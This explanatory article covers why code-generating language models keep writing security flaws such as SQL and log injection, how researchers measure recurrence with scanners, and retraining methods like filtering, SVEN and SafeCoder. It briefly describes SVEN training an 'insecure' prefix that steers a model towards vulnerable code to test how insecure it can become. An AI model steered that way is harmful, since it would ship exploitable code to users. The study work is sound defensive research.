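# Retraining code-generating AI models to remove recurring security flaws

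## How code generators are trained and how their security flaws are counted

A code generator is a large language model that people use to write code, on its own or inside a coding tool or agent. Some models specialise in code, while others, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, are general-purpose. Their code usually runs, but quite often it contains a security flaw, a mistake that an attacker could use to read or alter data or take over the program. Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding such flaws, regularly gives models short coding tasks that have both a safe and an unsafe solution. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models on average avoided the flaw in 56% of tasks, compared with 55% in its first report.

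When a programmer fixes a security flaw in AI-generated code, the model that wrote the code doesn't change and may produce the same flaw for someone else. Understanding the research on correcting the model itself requires some knowledge of how models learn to write code and how researchers decide that code is insecure.

### From public code to a working model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the basic loop that generates text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The choice is normally partly random, so the same request can produce different code each time.

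Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Training means adjusting the weights. In its simplest form the training software shows the model a real text, hides the next token, and computes a penalty:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

The loss is about 0.69 if the model assigns the correct token a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if it assigns 0.9. The software then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

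Developers train code generators in stages. A well-documented example is Mellum 2, a 12-billion-weight model from the programming-tool maker JetBrains (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Mellum 2 went through about 10.6 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, with the share of code rising from 23% to 42% and then 59%. Most of the code that such models learn from is public, open-source code, according to Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*. The loss formula has no term for security. If the public programs in the training text mostly do something in an unsafe way, the unsafe way is the probable continuation, and a model that gives it a high probability gets a low loss. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) suggests old public code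 as the reason why models passed only 29% of its tasks in Java, against 57% to 62% in three other languages. (Veracode calls this a hypothesis, and its test could not check it.)

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further with the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. For the version of Mellum 2 that answers directly, this stage used about 47 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the number used in pretraining. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as drawing out and formatting abilities the model already has, more than adding new ones.

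Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the open model of the same name, lists it as a separate stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. JetBrains did not use it.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. For code, the checker is commonly a set of tests that run the program, as the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) notes. Kojic and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each request. On their own coding tasks, the score was the fraction of tests that an answer passed. The software then compared each answer with the average of the others:

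advantage = score of this answer − average score of the other answers

If an answer passes 90% of the tests and the others average 60%, its advantage is 0.3, and training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write that answer. Answers that score below the average become less likely. Some of the tasks concerned security hardening, but this kind of score penalises an unsafe program only if a test exercises the unsafe part.

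Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed until its developer retrains it. Retraining, in the broad sense, is any further training of the weights, from light fine-tuning on a few thousand examples to training a new version.

### Two flaws, one local and one spread out

Researchers sort security flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Each CWE number identifies a type of flaw, or weakness, that can occur in many programs. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, listed 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

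SQL injection is CWE-89, and it ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Take a shop's website that looks up an item by the name a visitor typed:

```python
# Flawed: the visitor's text becomes part of the command
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Repaired: the visitor's text travels separately, as data
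cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

In the flawed version, the program inserts the visitor's text directly into the command, so text with the right punctuation can change what the command does. The repaired version uses a parameterised query, in which the command has a placeholder and the database receives the name as a value that it never interprets as SQL. MITRE's *CWE-89* recommends this repair. A reader needs to see only that one line to recognise the flaw and know how to fix it.

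Log injection, CWE-117, is harder to see. A log is the record that a program keeps of events, and administrators consult it after a break-in. Here a program records a failed login:

```python
def read_username(request):
    return request.form["username"]

def describe_failure(username):
    return "Login failed for " + username

def record(message):
    logging.warning(message)

def reject_login(request):
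    record(describe_failure(read_username(request)))
```

A visitor who puts a line break in the username can add a line of their own wording to the log, and that line can look like a genuine entry. No single function looks wrong by itself, because `record` is harmless when the message is fixed text and so is `describe_failure` when the names come from a vetted list. A reader can see the flaw only by tracing the username from the web form, through the sentence, into the log.

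Writing `repr(username)` in `describe_failure` is a short edit that turns a line break into visible characters. This fixes the flaw here, but any other function that passes a visitor's text to `record` needs the same care. In *CWE-117*, a page of secure-coding guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the repaired program rejects usernames with unexpected characters and also escapes line breaks in what it writes.

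Veracode's 2026 report gives models an average pass rate of 83% for SQL injection and 12% for log injection. Veracode attributes the gap to the fact that a model can repeat the pattern of a parameterised query, whereas preventing log injection requires following data through a program. That may well be right, but in each task the model only has to complete a single function from a comment, so the tasks do little to test whether it can follow data across many functions. Perhaps programmers seldom escape log text in public code, which would produce the same gap.

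### How a scanner finds flaws, and misses them

Pass rates like Veracode's come from a static analyser, a tool that checks code for weaknesses without running it. Simpler analysers match patterns. Bandit, a tool for Python, breaks a program into its grammatical structure and checks each piece against a set of rules, while Semgrep uses rules that resemble the code they match. CodeQL can also trace data from where it enters a program to where the program uses it. Pattern matching is enough to catch the flawed query above, but finding the log injection flaw in the login example requires tracing the username. OpenSSF lists a check for log injection in CodeQL but none in Bandit, so a researcher who scanned that program with Bandit alone could not count the flaw.

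Two measures describe an analyser's errors. Recall is the share of truly insecure programs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are truly insecure. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured both for Bandit and Semgrep on three sets of Python tasks, using a separate test of security as the truth. These are the results for programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote, counting only programs that did their job:

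| Task set | How the study judged security | Insecure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench | Live attacks on the running program | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | A language model as judge | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

The analysers missed nearly all the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus. On RiskyPy they caught nearly all of them, but only because they flagged about nine programs in ten, and a flagged program was hardly more likely to be insecure than any other. RiskyPy's tasks were chosen because they trigger analyser warnings. Many of the false alarms on BaxBench came from one Semgrep rule that flags any server accepting connections on every network address, which the tasks required.

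The ground-truth labels may also be unreliable. When two experienced engineers labelled 50 of the RiskyPy programs by hand, they agreed on only 33, because one was stricter than the other.

Analysers do much better when their rules are fitted to the tasks. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used 41 CodeQL rules, 12 of them written for its own coding scenarios. A hand check of 40 outputs found that the tool had raised one false alarm and missed two flaws. The sample is small, but the contrast with general-purpose rules is large.

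The choice of tool can even reverse a finding. The researchers behind *LLM-CSEC* (2025) had ten models write C and C++ code, once as a plain assistant and once as an assistant told to be secure. CodeQL found 37 types of weakness in the plain code and 29 in the secure version. Snyk Code, a commercial analyser, found 10 and 12. So the security instruction helped according to one scanner and slightly hurt according to the other. (Both numbers count types of weakness, so neither reveals how many flaws there were.)

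### Clean code that does not work

The security pass rate is the share of generated programs in which a given test finds none of the weaknesses it looks for. It can rise because a model has become worse at programming. For example, an analyser looking for SQL injection will pass a program that does nothing, crashes on its first line or leaves out the database. The following invented numbers describe 100 outputs from a model before and after a change meant to make it safer.

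| Invented count of 100 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works, no alert | 50 | 45 |
| Does not work, no alert | 20 | 45 |
| Works, alert | 25 | 6 |
| Does not work, alert | 5 | 4 |
| Security pass rate | 70% | 90% |
| Secure-and-functional rate | 50% | 45% |

The security pass rate rises by 20 points, but the number of usable programs falls. The secure-and-functional rate also falls, because it counts only programs that both do the requested job and pass the security test. Errors in the security test still affect this rate. If the analyser missed a flaw in 10 of the 50 working programs, the true rate before the change was 40%.

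Lunghi and colleagues got a result close to the invented table when they tried a method that sends Semgrep's report back to the model and has it rewrite the program. With one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the share of RiskyPy programs that Semgrep flagged fell from 74.0% to 1.4%. But 52.0% of the programs now had no alerts and did not work. By the separate security judge's measure, the share that was both working and secure fell from 31.5% to 27.4%. The method did not change the model's weights, so the result is not evidence about retraining. But the same measurement problem applies to any method that uses one analyser both to guide a model and to grade it. In all 12 of the study's comparisons on RiskyPy, such guidance produced significantly more working programs without alerts, but by the separate judge's measure the gain was significant in only two.

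Functional tests have the opposite weakness, because they can pass code that is insecure. Both versions of the shop's query return the same items for ordinary names, so a test that uses only ordinary names gives the same result for both. Ji and colleagues point out that developers often train code generators to do well on functional benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that tests whether code works but not whether it is secure.

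### Gonze's argument

Suppose a programmer at the shop notices the flawed query and replaces it with the parameterised one. The shop's program is now safe in that spot. The weights that made the flawed line probable have not moved, and the next shop's programmer gets a draw from the same probabilities. Lucas Gonze built an argument on this situation in a short blog post about generated code and application security. The post contains no data. Set out as numbered steps, it runs:

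1. Generated code is new each time. A shared software library stays stable, so people can find its flaws and repair them, and the repairs accumulate; with generated code they do not.
2. The only way to accumulate repairs to standard patterns is to retrain the code generator.
3. Code generators are complex and opaque, and the complexity is fundamental to them.
4. Retraining is a non-linear process.
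5. It is therefore hard to keep a code generator from writing the same security flaws again and again.

Gonze does not define "opacity" or "non-linear". Opacity can be taken to mean the lack of a usable account of which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. Training is non-linear if its effects are out of proportion to the data added, do not simply add up, or spread to behaviours that nobody trained. With these definitions, published experiments can test the premises, starting with the assumption underlying the whole argument, that a model repeats its flaws from one program to the next.

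## When a flaw counts as recurring

Three findings can look like evidence that a code generator repeats its flaws: the model often writes insecure code, it writes the same flaw in many different programs, or the flaw still appears after the developer releases a new version of the model.

A flaw is recurring when the same model produces it again across different programs, wordings of a request or types of application. Suppose two models each write 100 programs, and 40 of each model's programs are insecure (the numbers are invented). Model A's 40 programs all contain SQL injection, which is a recurring flaw, while model B's each contain a different weakness. The average flaw rate is the same, but a single lasting repair would prevent 40 flaws in model A and only one in model B. This difference matters for Gonze's argument. If model A's next version writes SQL injection just as often, the flaw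 has also survived any retraining in between.

### Average flaw rates

The oldest measurements are averages over many programs. In 2021 Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI described Codex, the model behind the first version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and scored it by whether its programs passed functional tests. That year Pearce and colleagues at New York University tested Copilot's security in 89 scenarios and found that about 40% of its programs were vulnerable. Later papers still quote that figure, although the model tested is long out of date.

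AppSec Santa (2026), a website about security tools, gave 89 prompts to each of six newer models, ran five scanners on the 534 programs and checked every alert. About one program in four contained a confirmed flaw. That is lower than the 40% found in 2021, but the two studies used different prompts, scanners and lists of weaknesses, so the drop does not measure improvement in the models.

The share of flawed programs is uninformative for complete applications, because nearly all of them contain a flaw. *AI generated code found to produce predictable weaknesses* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) reported on 1,760 codebases that 16 models wrote for Secure Code Warrior, a secure-coding company. The codebases averaged 15 confirmed vulnerabilities each, 4.3 of them severe, and contained 86 types of weakness in all. The most common was writing sensitive information into log files. This suggests a recurring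 flaw, but a weakness can be the most common across 16 models combined even if no single model repeats it often.

### The same model and the same flaw

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, measured repetition within each model. They had six models write 1,050 programs, including 900 web applications of five types (online shops, internal company tools, social networks, blogs and dashboards). Each model wrote 150 of these applications, 30 of each type, from 25 tasks each worded five ways and another 25 worded one way.

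The researchers scanned the programs with CodeQL and Semgrep. They then linked each alert to the user action that the surrounding code served, choosing from a list of 59 actions such as logging in or uploading a file. The thing they counted was a pair, for example "saving a record" together with "SQL injection", and each pair counted at most once per program. For most of their measures, recurrence in a group of programs is:

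recurrence = pairs found in at least two programs ÷ pairs found in at least one program

If the online shops a model generates contain 20 different pairs, and 8 of those appear in two or more shops, recurrence is 40%. The four measures differ in which programs they compare.

| Measure | What it compares | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same feature | Programs that offer the same user action | 31% (Grok) | 51% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
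| Reworded request | Five wordings of one task | 12% (Grok) | 36% (Composer) |
| Same application type | All programs of one type, such as shops | 28% (Grok) | 46% (Composer) |
| Across types | Share of one type's pairs that also occur in any other type | 42% (GPT-5.2) | 59% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

(Composer is a model from Cursor, which makes a programming tool of the same name. The sixth and fifth models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash, fall between the extremes in every row.)

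A score of 46% means that 46% of the distinct pairs occurred more than once, not that the model repeats a flaw in 46% of its programs. A pair that occurs in two shops counts as much as one that occurs in all thirty. The scores for reworded requests are also low. When a model wrote the same application from five different wordings, most of the pairs appeared in only one version. Five programs give a pair few chances to appear twice, but some of these flaws probably result from the random choice of tokens.

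For every model, flaws recurred more often across application types than within a type, by 17 points on average. Kordonsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the flaws are the model's coding habits. About half of the pairs found in one type of application also appeared in another. For example, a model that leaves a shop's login code open to attack tends to do the same in a blog's. If the flaws came from the subject matter instead, a flaw found in one shop would often return in other shops but seldom appear in a blog.

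The comparison is uneven because the test across types is easier to pass. A pair has to appear in a second program out of about 30 to pass within a type, but in only one of about 120 programs to pass across types. Suppose a model produces a pair with a probability of 2% in every program, whatever the type. If the pair appears in at least one shop, the chance that a second shop has it is about 27%, but the chance that at least one of the 120 other programs has it is about 91%. A good part of the 17-point lead may therefore come from the difference in definitions. The last row's score is better evidence of a habit than its lead over the row above, because flaws specific to one type of application would score near zero in that row.

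A single omission may also account for much of this pattern. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the researchers list recurring flaws for 22 user actions, and 15 of the entries include a missing limit on how often a visitor can send a request.

The labels come from scanners, and a manual audit found that 82% of CodeQL's alerts and 74% of Semgrep's were genuine. False alarms can look exactly like a recurring flaw, because a rule that wrongly flags a harmless way of writing something will flag it each time the model writes it that way. Kordonsky and colleagues reply that an error in one tool is an unlikely explanation because both scanners produced consistent patterns. The study covers only web applications, so it doesn't show whether the same models repeat flaws as often in other code, such as C programs for small devices.

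The models share many recurring flaws, but each also has recognisable habits of its own. The researchers checked each model's programs against another model's list of recurring flaws. That list covered 16.4 percentage points less of what Semgrep found than the model's own list did, but it still covered almost three quarters as much.

*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) provides similar evidence. Three models received identical requests for small automation scripts, and only three of the vulnerabilities were unique to one model. For instance, every script that watched a folder for new files could be steered to files outside that folder. If separately trained models share a flaw, its cause is probably something they have in common.

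### From one release to the next

Since July 2025 Veracode has repeatedly tested new models for four weaknesses in four programming languages, with five tasks for each combination. In the first round, announced in *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), Veracode found flaws in 45% of cases, a security pass rate of 55%. The average pass rate was still 55% in spring 2026 and 56% in July 2026. It rose to 62% in October 2026, which Veracode called the first meaningful gain since the series began.

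Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the last two rounds by weakness:

| Weakness | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

(Cross-site scripting means putting a visitor's text into a web page without neutralising it, so that the text can run as a program in other people's browsers.)

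The table appears to show two flaws that models mostly avoid and two that have persisted through more than a year of new releases, but the figures are inconsistent. Vonk noticed that the four weaknesses average about 50% in October, while the headline figure is 62%. The July report has the same problem. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives averages of 52% for general-purpose models and 51% for models that specialise in code, so the overall average cannot be the 56% it reports.

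Veracode does not explain the difference, but the numbers probably describe different sets of models. The 11 models on the July leaderboard average 56.3%, and Vonk found that the 18 on the October leaderboard average 62.1%. So the headline figure seems to cover only the models new to each round, while the breakdowns seem to pool all of the more than 100 models Veracode has tested.

If that explanation is right, the breakdowns would change slowly even if new models improved quickly. If 100 earlier models averaged 15.4% on cross-site scripting, 18 new ones would have to average roughly a third to lift the pooled figure to 18%. The same calculation for log injection gives the new models an average of only 13% or 14%. On this reading, recent models have made almost no progress on log injection but real progress on cross-site scripting, which the table doesn't show.

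Veracode's July and October averages cover different models, so part of the gain between them may come from which companies happened to release models. Veracode also announced that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol had reached 73%, breaking a previous high of 68%, but it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025, so the best score rose by one point in a year. Veracode sells scanners and has an interest in concluding that generated code needs scanning, although that doesn't make its measurements wrong.

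Following successive models from the same developer avoids the problem of a changing field. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) did this for 32 models from seven developers, with three successive releases from each. The models completed 119 short tasks covering 31 weaknesses in five languages, 100 times each, producing 380,800 programs. The researchers ran each program instead of scanning its code, once against functional tests and once against an input designed to trigger the weakness.

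Every developer's main model wrote code that was both secure and functional more often at its newest release than at its first. Google's rate rose from roughly 38% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 66% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the share of Google's programs that worked and were insecure hardly changed, at around 30%, because the newer model also wrote working code much more often. OpenAI's share of such programs fell from 30% to 13%, the lowest of any developer.

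The rates of two weaknesses, log injection and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), barely changed. In nearly every model, almost all the working programs for each were insecure. The flawed Python programs for log injection wrote the visitor's message into the log unchanged, much like the failed-login example above. In HTTP response splitting, line breaks in a visitor's text let an attacker rewrite part of a web server's reply. Only OpenAI's models improved on this flaw. GPT-5 avoided it in more than half of its working programs, but the next release lost part of that gain.

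Other flaws came back after a release had mostly removed them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped passing a user's text to a function that runs it as code (eval injection, CWE-95), but Gemini 3.1 Pro did it again. The newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek also did worse on a text-search task than earlier ones, which used a plain search. The newer models treated the user's search term as a regular expression, a pattern that, if badly chosen, can keep a program busy for a very long time. Some of these results rest on only one or two tasks, and Santos de Moura and colleagues present them as observations about those tasks rather than about the weakness in general.

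Santos de Moura and colleagues left out Anthropic's models because an earlier study, *Smarter, but Not Safer* by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, had already tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on the same tasks. Log injection and HTTP response splitting stayed near the maximum in that study too. Across the two studies, log injection persisted through new versions in ten product lines (nine if GPT is counted once).

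A flaw that survives a dozen releases may be hard to remove by retraining, or developers may never have tried to remove it. Developers retrain models for many reasons, and these studies cannot show whether any of them tried to fix log injection. Its persistence therefore doesn't prove that retraining can't remove it.

### Harder tasks and coding agents

Both sets of tasks ask for a single function. Ilya Kabanov's July 2026 study included larger jobs. Kabanov gave 200 tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some asked for short snippets. The others placed the model inside a real open-source project and asked for a feature that had once introduced a known vulnerability there. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, the models produced working code in 83% to 95% of cases, but code that was both working and secure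 in only 24% to 36%. An earlier generation of models produced working code in 44% to 61% of cases.

The security company Checkmarx paid for the study, and Kabanov's organisation kept control of the design and conclusions. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* presents the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, and Lagonsin presents it as a share of all answers. Because so much of the code worked, the two methods give results only a few percentage points apart.

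Both this study and the one by Santos de Moura and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. It wrote secure, working code 66% of the time in one study and at most 36% in the other. A flaw rate therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model, so rates from different studies cannot be combined to show a trend.

Coding agents also repeat security flaws, although they have more chances to notice them than a model giving a single answer. An agent is a model in a loop of software that lets it read a project, run its code and revise it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the benchmark behind Kabanov's larger tasks to test agents, using 186 tasks from 100 projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet solved 11.8% of them both correctly and securely, and 79.3% of the agent solutions that passed the functional tests were insecure. That model is several generations old, but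 the newer models in the study by Kordonsky and colleagues also repeated their flaws while working inside Cursor's built-in agent.

Requiring agents to spend effort on security can improve their code. Kabanov found that telling a model to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 points on the project tasks. Requiring it to write down possible attacks before coding raised the share of solutions that were both secure and functional to 43–49%, and a separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. The additional steps took four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

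### Whether size or reasoning helps

There is little evidence that larger models will stop producing security flaws without being retrained specifically for security. In Veracode's July figures, models with more than 100 billion weights had an average security pass rate of 53%, while medium and small models both averaged 51%. By October the large models had reached 55% and the small ones were still at 51%, according to Vonk. Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 comparisons between a developer's main model and a smaller model from the same developer. In 13 of them, they found no significant difference in the share of programs that worked but were insecure. In eight of the other nine, the smaller model was worse. Size seems to improve security a little, but far less than it improves a model's ability to write code that works.

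Reasoning may help, but the evidence is mixed. Veracode suggests that the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before its answer act as a kind of code review. In July, reasoning models averaged 56% and the others 51%. In 2025, the gap was much larger between GPT-5, which scored 70%, and GPT-5-chat, a version without reasoning, which scored 52%. But OpenAI may have trained those two models differently in other ways, and other companies' reasoning models, such as Grok 4 at 55%, did not make the same jump.

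DeepSeek's results fit poorly with the idea that reasoning accounts for gains in security. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran its models without reasoning, and the share of programs that worked but were insecure still fell by 9 points over three releases. For Moonshot, whose models all reasoned, it fell by 4. Kabanov tested the idea more directly by asking the same models to reason harder. Security did not improve, and the number of working solutions halved. In several cases, a model's planning notes included the right defence, but the code it then wrote was still vulnerable.

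That last observation makes it less likely that models repeat flaws because they lack the knowledge to avoid them. Kabanov also found that models often identified the correct protection when asked about it directly. Answering questions about a flaw and avoiding it in code therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, and training could improve one without the other.

### Why models may repeat flaws

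The most common explanation for recurring flaws is that models imitate old or careless public code in their training text. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) summarises a study by Kharma and colleagues of 200 tasks in four languages, in which models often used outdated methods instead of security features added to Java in recent years. This fits the explanation, as does the large number of flaws that different models share, since their developers draw on much the same public code. But this evidence is indirect. To show the cause, a researcher would have to change the training data and see whether the flaw changed too, as experiments on filtering and fine-tuning do.

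Whether models imitate flawed code in the prompt is a separate question and easier to test. *SoK* (2025), short for "systematisation of knowledge", reports an experiment in which six models saw an example of either vulnerable or repaired code before writing their own. The vulnerable example raised the rate of flaws by only 1.0 to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant. Because the experiment tested a single example in a prompt, it is not evidence against models learning flaws from millions of examples in training.

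Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the tools a task provides had a stronger influence. One group of tasks involved reading files in YAML, a format for settings, where an unsafe reader can let a malicious file run commands. The Python tasks came with an unsafe reader imported, and about 80% of the working programs were insecure. The JavaScript tasks used a library that is safe by default, and none of the working programs were insecure.

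A second case involved login tokens, which a program must check for forgery. Models left a gap in 73% of working programs in Go and 71% in C, but in only 4% in Python, because the usual Python library won't read a token until the programmer names the checking method. The same 32 models wrote all of this code, so they seem to take the shortest route that the language or library offers, whether or not it is safe. If so, changing a library could remove some recurring flaws without retraining. It would not help much with log injection, which stayed near the maximum in all five languages.

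Another proposed cause is that people rarely ask for security. Veracode's prompts and those of Santos de Moura and colleagues don't mention it, because ordinary programmers often don't either. If a prompt asks only for a login page, a flawed page that lets people log in satisfies it. Kabanov's general instruction about security helped only a little, which suggests that leaving security out of the prompt explains only part of the problem. Listing possible attacks helped more, which suggests that models do better when they have to work out what security means for the task.

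Another suggested cause is that models are now trained on flawed code written by earlier models. Veracode estimates that AI writes about half of the code in teams that use these tools. Some of that code ends up in public projects, where developers collect it to train the next model. A flaw common in one generation's code could therefore become more common in the next generation's training data. This is plausible, but none of these studies follows a flaw from one model's code into a later model's. It also cannot explain how the problem began, because Copilot was already writing vulnerable programs in 2021, when there was little model-written code to train on.

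Veracode argues in its July report that more training data will not solve cross-site scripting and log injection, because a model writing a single function has no information about where its data came from. Santos de Moura and colleagues disagree about log injection and HTTP response splitting, and recommend that developers add examples of both to their fine-tuning data. In their tasks, the secure program differs from the insecure one by a single step, removing the line breaks, and GPT-5 included that step more than half the time for HTTP response splitting.

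## Retraining on examples of secure and insecure code

A developer who wants a code generator to stop writing a flaw can change the examples it learns from. The simplest way is to leave flawed code out of the training text. A developer can also collect versions of programs from before and after a security repair and train the model to write the repaired version. Both methods use a fixed set of examples assembled before training starts.

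### Leaving flawed code out

If models write flawed code because they imitate flawed public code, removing that code from their training data should help. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, tested this with CodeT5, a small pretrained model from 2021. They don't say which size they used. They took 113,811 Python functions from public projects, each with a short description, and ran Bandit on them. Bandit flagged 6,965, about 6%, for problems such as outdated encryption, passwords written into the code and SQL commands assembled from text. Xia and Alalfi then trained one copy of the model on all the functions and another on the 106,846 that passed.

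Both models received five requests that often lead to insecure code. On three of them (encrypting text, running a shell command and evaluating an expression), both wrote useless code, in one case repeating the same two lines 54 times. On the fourth, reading stored data from a file, both wrote safe code. They differed only on the fifth, a database lookup, where the model trained on unfiltered code inserted the username into the SQL command and the model trained on filtered code used placeholders. Neither lookup program ran without corrections.

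Xia and Alalfi call this weak evidence that filtering helps, and a difference on one request out of five could easily be chance. The experiment also filtered only the data used in the last part of training. CodeT5 had already been pretrained on unfiltered public code, so both copies started with whatever patterns they had learned from it. A better test would filter the pretraining text of a capable model, but that means paying for pretraining twice, once with the filter and once without.

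A filter also removes only the flaws its scanner detects. Bandit has no check for log injection, so functions that write a visitor's text directly into a log would stay in the training set. Filtering doesn't add safe code either, so if most public code for a task is flawed, even a perfect filter would leave the model with few examples of how to do that task.

### Training on repairs

Public projects record each change to their code as a commit. A commit that repairs a security flaw therefore provides two versions of a program that do the same job, one insecure and one secure.

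He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, used such pairs to develop a method called SVEN. It doesn't change the model's weights, so strictly speaking it isn't retraining. Instead, it trains a prefix, a short series of numerical vectors fed to the model before the user's request. The prefix is only about 0.1% of the model's size, but it influences every token that follows. He and Vechev trained one prefix to steer the model towards secure code and another to steer it towards insecure code, so that they could also test how insecure its code could become.

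Most of a program stays the same when someone repairs it, and only the changed part makes it secure or insecure. SVEN therefore treats the two parts differently. On the changed tokens, one loss term raises the probability of the right token under the matching prefix, and another contrasts the two prefixes. For a token in the secure program, the contrast is:

loss = −log(p with secure prefix ÷ (p with secure prefix + p with insecure prefix))

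For example, the token might begin a call that sanitises a visitor's text. If the model gives it a probability of 0.4 with either prefix, the loss is 0.69. If the probability is 0.6 with the secure prefix and 0.1 with the insecure one, the loss is 0.15. A third term penalises any departure from the original model's probabilities on the unchanged tokens, to preserve the model's ability to program.

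The secure prefix raised the security pass rate of CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion weights, from 59.1% to 92.3%, while the insecure prefix lowered it to 36.8%. The model's HumanEval scores stayed close to their original values. The training set had only 803 pairs covering nine weaknesses, and a quarter of them concerned SQL injection.

SafeCoder, by He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, applies the same idea to the weights themselves. It works during instruction tuning. Each security example consists of a request, a secure program and an insecure program. In one example the request is for a function that creates an RSA key, which is used in encryption, and the two programs differ in a single number:

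```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)  # secure
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)  # insecure, because the key is too short
```

Ordinary training would give every token in these programs equal importance, although on average only about 9% of the tokens in SafeCoder's examples differ between the two versions. SafeCoder uses a mask, which is 1 for a token that differs and 0 for one that doesn't. For each token, the losses are:

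loss in the secure program = −mask × log(p)

loss in the insecure program = −mask × log(1 − p)

The second formula is the unlikelihood loss. If "1024" is one token and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the loss is −log(0.2), or 1.61. Once training has pushed the probability down to 0.1, the loss is −log(0.9), or 0.11, and there is little left to correct. The first formula gives "2048" a high loss until that token becomes probable. The shared tokens, such as `key` and `RSA`, contribute nothing.

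He and colleagues mixed the security examples with an ordinary instruction set 5 or 12 times as large, so that the model would also learn to be useful. They compared each model with a copy that had only the ordinary training:

| Model | Security pass rate, ordinary | Security pass rate, SafeCoder | HumanEval, ordinary | HumanEval, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
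| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

(The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of weights.)

The security pass rate rose by 21 to 30 percentage points, with little loss of usefulness. All six models scored slightly lower on HumanEval, but only CodeLlama scored lower on MBPP, another set of Python problems.

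The security test was narrow, however. It had 60 coding scenarios, and CodeQL checked for a single weakness in each. Most of the scenarios were chosen to match the weaknesses and languages in the training set, and CodeQL had also helped select the training examples. He and colleagues measured security and programming ability on different tasks, so they could not calculate how often the generated code was both secure and functional.

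They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. StarCoder-1B's security pass rate fell from 92.1% to 79.9% when training counted every token instead of only those that differed, and to 87.0% without the unlikelihood loss. It fell furthest, to 74.1%, when they trained the model on only SVEN's pairs, without the new ones they had collected.

The new pairs mattered because training did little to prevent weaknesses that were missing from the training set. On those weaknesses, StarCoder-1B's pass rate fell from 61.4% to 57.4%, and CodeLlama's and Phi-2's hardly changed. Only Mistral's improved, from 57.7% to 67.4%. Developers using SafeCoder would therefore need examples of nearly every weakness they wanted to prevent.

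### Why good examples are scarce

He and colleagues searched public projects on GitHub for repairs, and very few commits made it through their checks:

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Commits searched | 145 million |
| Message suggests a security fix, and the change is small | 150,000 |
| CodeQL can analyse the project | 25,000 |
| CodeQL finds the weakness before the change but not after | 1,211 |
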